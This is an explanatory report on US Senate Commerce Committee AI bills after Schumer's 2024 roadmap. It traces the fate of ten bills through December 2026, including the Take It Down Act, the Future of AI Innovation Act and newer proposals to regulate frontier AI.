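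Cruz also warned that the committee was taking the first steps towards "heavy-handed AI regulation" on the European model, but he later said that only one of the day's AI bills contemplated mandatory standards and certification for AI systems. That bill's lead sponsor, his fellow Republican Thune, defended it as a light-touch alternative to Biden's order. Cruz tried to narrow the bill's enforcement, but Thune opposed the change and it failed on a voice vote.

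Five of Cruz's amendments to AI bills failed, but ten others passed in packages that the two sides had settled beforehand, not counting changes to his own bill on intimate deepfakes. Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) is therefore misleading because it mentioned only his defeats, and so is DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), a law firm's summary that called his efforts unsuccessful.

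One of those ten amendments directed the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should assess whether their systems affect some groups worse than others. The committee accepted it as part of the Future of AI Innovation Act without debating it. Only ten weeks earlier, Schumer had asked the chairs for bills to "curb harmful bias". Cantwell and her colleagues may have accepted the amendment to get the bill through, though none of them explained the decision at the markup.

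Democrats also dropped some of their own ideas. Markey wanted NIST to develop ways to measure AI's energy use and environmental effects, which companies would report voluntarily. Hickenlooper, who led the bill Markey wanted to amend, said the proposal needed more bipartisan support, and Markey withdrew it because he did not have the votes.

At the end of the meeting, Cruz said he had let several bills pass by voice vote only to keep things moving. He said many still needed "considerable work", and he would not support "a number of them" on the Senate floor until senators had done it. The consultancy FGS Global overstated this as a threat to oppose the bills in general. Thune had just reminded the committee that the Senate would meet for only a handful of days in September. With so little floor time, most bills could pass only if no senator objected, so Cruz's narrower warning was still serious.

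## Which roadmap priorities became Commerce Committee bills, and what happened to them

On 31 July 2024, the Commerce Committee approved ten AI-related bills. Nine dealt with subjects that the roadmap also covered, but senators had introduced five of the ten before the roadmap came out. By December 2026, only one of the ten, the Take It Down Act, had become law.

### The ten bills

The committee approved the CREATE AI Act by 19 votes to 7 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). It approved the other nine bills by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Five of those nine were approved in a single block, along with bills on sea turtles, hotel fees and earthquakes.

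The table lists the bills in order of introduction. "Lapsed" means that a bill died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025 and could advance only if reintroduced.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Purpose | Closest request in the roadmap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Heinrich, Young | July 2023 | Give NAIRR a basis in law | Pass this bill | Lapsed; a House committee approved a new version in June 2026 |
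| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Luján, Thune | October 2023 | Set up facilities for testing AI systems | Fund AI testing facilities at NIST | Lapsed; Luján planned a new version |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Thune, Klobuchar | November 2023 | Require transparency and risk assessments for AI used in important decisions | Consider transparency rules and, if necessary, duties for high-risk uses | Lapsed |
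| Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Warner, Blackburn | February 2024 | Help American companies take part in setting technical standards for AI | No close match | Lapsed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young | 18 April 2024 | Give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law; fund testing and prizes | Fund prizes like the bill's; separately, fund the institute | Lapsed; returned as S. 3952, still in committee in August 2026 |
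| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Cantwell, Moran | 23 May 2024 | Pay for scholarships and training in AI | Fund education programmes at the National Science Foundation | Lapsed; a House committee approved a bill of the same name in June 2026 |
| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Cantwell, Moran | 11 June 2024 | Produce AI training materials for small businesses | Find ways to help small businesses use AI | Lapsed |
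| Take It Down Act (S. 4569) | Cruz, Klobuchar | June 2024 | Ban the sharing of intimate images without consent, including fakes | Consider legislation on such images | Lapsed; a new version became law on 19 May 2025 |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Young, Schatz | June 2024 | Run a public information campaign about AI | Consider legislation for such a campaign | Lapsed |
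| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Hickenlooper, Capito | July 2024 | Write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, including by outside evaluators | Support auditing standards | Lapsed; Hickenlooper planned a new version |

Reports disagreed about how many AI bills the committee advanced. FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* counted nine but did not list them all. MeriTalk and a law firm's summary on JD Supra (2024) both counted eight, leaving out the Take It Down Act and the bill on technical standards. The Take It Down Act covers real photographs as well as fakes, so a reporter could reasonably have left it off a list of AI bills. FedScoop may have counted only one of those two bills.

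Most of the bills would have funded research, produced guidance or trained people, but Thune's accountability bill would have placed duties on companies. According to JD Supra, it would have required companies using AI in decisions about housing, jobs, credit or health care to publish transparency reports in some cases. It would also have had the Commerce Department issue testing standards for AI used in critical infrastructure, criminal justice and biometric identification. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), another law firm's summary, was therefore wrong to say that only the Take It Down Act would change substantive law.

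The CREATE AI Act was the most contested of the ten. According to JD Supra, Cruz was concerned that it would let agencies move taxpayers' data into a shared repository without their written consent.

### How far the roadmap caused them

Schumer presented the votes as a result of his process. He said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees* that many of the bills were "exactly what I had in mind" when he created the AI Working Group, and that they built on its recommendations. The next day, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he cited the bills as progress in drafting AI legislation since the roadmap's release.

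The roadmap named only two of the ten bills, both of which already existed. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted the Senate to pass the CREATE AI Act, and it cited the Future of AI Innovation Act for one section. Seven other bills matched a recommendation in the roadmap. The tenth, on technical standards, had no close counterpart, although the roadmap did ask for standard ways of testing AI and more cooperation with allies. The roadmap also cited the AI Grand Challenges Act, which was not among the ten bills that received a vote.

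The dates also weaken Schumer's account, because the roadmap could not have prompted the five bills introduced before its release on 15 May 2024, though it could endorse them. Heinrich and Young's CREATE AI Act was introduced before the forums began.

Among the five later bills, the NSF AI Education Act came only eight days after the roadmap, so Cantwell and Moran had probably been drafting it for some time. Hickenlooper was already preparing his auditing bill when the roadmap appeared. Cruz, who had no part in writing the roadmap, introduced the Take It Down Act after hearing from the family of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her.

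The public awareness bill is the one the roadmap most likely influenced directly. The roadmap called for a campaign on the "benefits of, risks relating to, and prevalence of AI", and the bill's wording, as Mintz quotes it, is almost identical. But Young helped write both texts, and he may have had a draft of the bill before the roadmap came out.

Schumer was therefore right that the bills and the recommendations addressed many of the same issues, but mostly wrong to suggest that the recommendations came first. On the day of the roadmap's release, he himself told the Senate that the Commerce Committee was already looking at legislation on AI innovation.

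### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, without a law from Congress. A later president could therefore close it or change its purpose. Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn introduced a bill on 18 April 2024 to prevent that. The bill would also have created facilities for testing AI models with the national laboratories, opened government datasets to the public and funded prize competitions known as grand challenges.

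The sponsors credited different advisers, the outside experts on the National AI Advisory Committee, which an earlier bill by Cantwell and Young had created. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI* says the sponsors based provisions on that panel's reports. Cantwell also credited the panel when her committee approved the bill in July.

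Four weeks after the bill's introduction, the roadmap cited it only as a model for grand challenges. In a separate item, the four senators asked Congress to fund the institute, but not to establish it in law. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, whereas a law would have given the institute a mission that only Congress could change. The omission is odd because Young helped write both the bill and the roadmap. Schumer and Rounds do not seem to have objected to the idea, since FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists both as cosponsors. They must have joined late, because neither was among the seven sponsors the committee named on 31 July.

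More than 45 companies, trade groups and AI safety organisations urged senators to pass the bill in the week of the vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The House Science Committee approved its own bill on the institute. In September it also approved the CREATE AI Act, which left that bill ready for a floor vote in both chambers, Axios (2024) reported.

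### The failed year-end package

With little floor time left, Schumer hoped to attach AI measures to legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. He and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, discussed adding a package to the annual defence bill or a spending bill. After the November election, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found some Republicans still hopeful, and more optimistic than Democrats, that a version of the AI Safety Institute bill would become law. In a letter of 21 November, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), a group of organisations asked the leaders of both chambers for "swift and decisive action" on AI before the session ended.

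But Republicans now had a good reason to wait, because they had won the White House and the Senate and could write AI bills on their own terms from January. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation predicted this in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), noting that some Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad. Axios (2024) reported that Democrats mainly wanted to use the 24 remaining legislative days to confirm Biden's judicial nominees.

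The talks had collapsed by the first week of December, according to the National Association of Counties article *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*. The final defence bill included an AI security centre at the National Security Agency and several military pilot programmes. It left out the Schumer-Johnson package and NAIRR, as Axios reported.

Schumer gave his explanation on the Senate floor on 10 December. He said that he and Johnson had agreed to get AI legislation done that year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the election, according to GovInfo's record. Axios supported part of this, reporting that a few Republican senators, including Cruz, had kept AI bills out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Young told Axios that nobody had offered a substantive objection to the Future of AI Innovation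 Act. That was unfair to Cruz, who had argued against the bill at length in July. Young also offered to rename the bill or edit it to meet anyone's concerns.

Republican resistance was probably the main reason for the failure, but Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and had left little time for a floor debate. Cantwell did not formally report the Future of AI Innovation Act to the Senate until 18 December, the day the Senate passed the defence bill, and the act lapsed two weeks later.

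### The institute's new name and the bill's return

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952, with Young now the lead sponsor.

The new version renamed the centre but kept most of the original plan. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST 90 days to establish the centre, which would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It would work from public information and whatever companies chose to share. Its tasks would include studying safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The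 Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still had "AI Safety Institute" in one of its headings.

S. 3952 then stalled. In August 2026 Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed it as in committee. The bill's latest recorded action was an order for a corrected printing. Cruz, who had opposed the 2024 version, now chaired the committee and controlled its markups.

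The House moved further on 25 June 2026, when its Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the at most $10 million Congress had provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee also approved a new CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to none. *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, lists the NSF AI Education Act among the other bills approved that day.

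### Why the Take It Down Act passed

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or realistic fakes made with AI or other software. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

The act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could misuse the process to take down lawful material, since platforms with 48 hours to act may remove it before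 checking.

Even this bill did not become law on the first attempt. The Senate passed it without objection in December 2024, but the House did not act before the session ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

The subject helped, because the victims were easy to identify and few politicians wanted to defend the people who had harmed them. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because in July 2024 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of fake intimate images sue, and the House never voted on it that year.

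The Take It Down Act had stronger backing from those now in power. Ted Cruz, who had done the most to hold up the other AI bills, wrote it, and he became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump promised in a speech to Congress to sign it. The bill also had no connection to Biden's executive order or the AI Safety Institute. This suggests that Republicans were willing to regulate a particular harmful use of AI, and even to put duties on technology companies, while many still distrusted bills about AI in general.

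### Priorities without an approved bill

**Privacy.** In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. The draft would have limited the data companies could collect, overridden many state privacy laws and let people sue over some violations. Open Legal Blog Archive (2024) describes the roadmap's support for a federal privacy law as a likely reference to the draft.

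Those last two provisions were a compromise on disputes that had blocked earlier bills. Republicans wanted one national standard, while Democrats preferred the stricter laws of some states, according to the law firm Steptoe. Cruz opposed giving individuals a new right to sue. In June, McMorris Rodgers cancelled a committee vote on the bill after House Republican leaders objected. Cantwell had hoped for a vote in her committee at the end of July, but DLA Piper noted that the bill was not on the agenda.

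**Content provenance.** Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act on 11 July 2024. It would have had NIST develop standards for attaching information about a file's origin and for detecting AI-generated media. Companies offering generative AI tools would have had to let users attach this information, and the bill would have banned removing it to deceive people. The bill went further than the roadmap by restricting the use of labelled work to train AI without the owner's permission.

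The committee did not vote on it that month, and the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Thune's accountability bill covered a small part of the same subject. It called for research on provenance and would have required large internet platforms to tell users when they were using generative AI.

**Self-driving vehicles.** None of the bills on the July agenda provided the federal framework that the roadmap called for. The Commerce Committee had approved such a bill, the AV START Act, in 2017, but it never reached a Senate floor vote because several Democrats thought its safety rules were too weak.

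**A risk regime based on capabilities.** The committee approved no bill in 2024 that based its rules on what an AI system can do. Thune's accountability bill came closest to a system of risk rules, but it sorted AI systems by use. A powerful general-purpose model would have faced the bill's strictest requirements only when someone used it for a purpose such as criminal justice. The Future of AI Innovation Act and the VET AI Act would have supported only voluntary testing of capabilities.

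Cantwell moved towards binding rules in October 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her six-point framework, under which NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models, and the government and outside groups would test them continuously. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review, and developers would have to report serious incidents. The framework had no bill text, and her staff had not settled the penalties. Thune, now majority leader, was working on his own AI bill without her, while Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws".

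Other members of Congress have drafted proposals that go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
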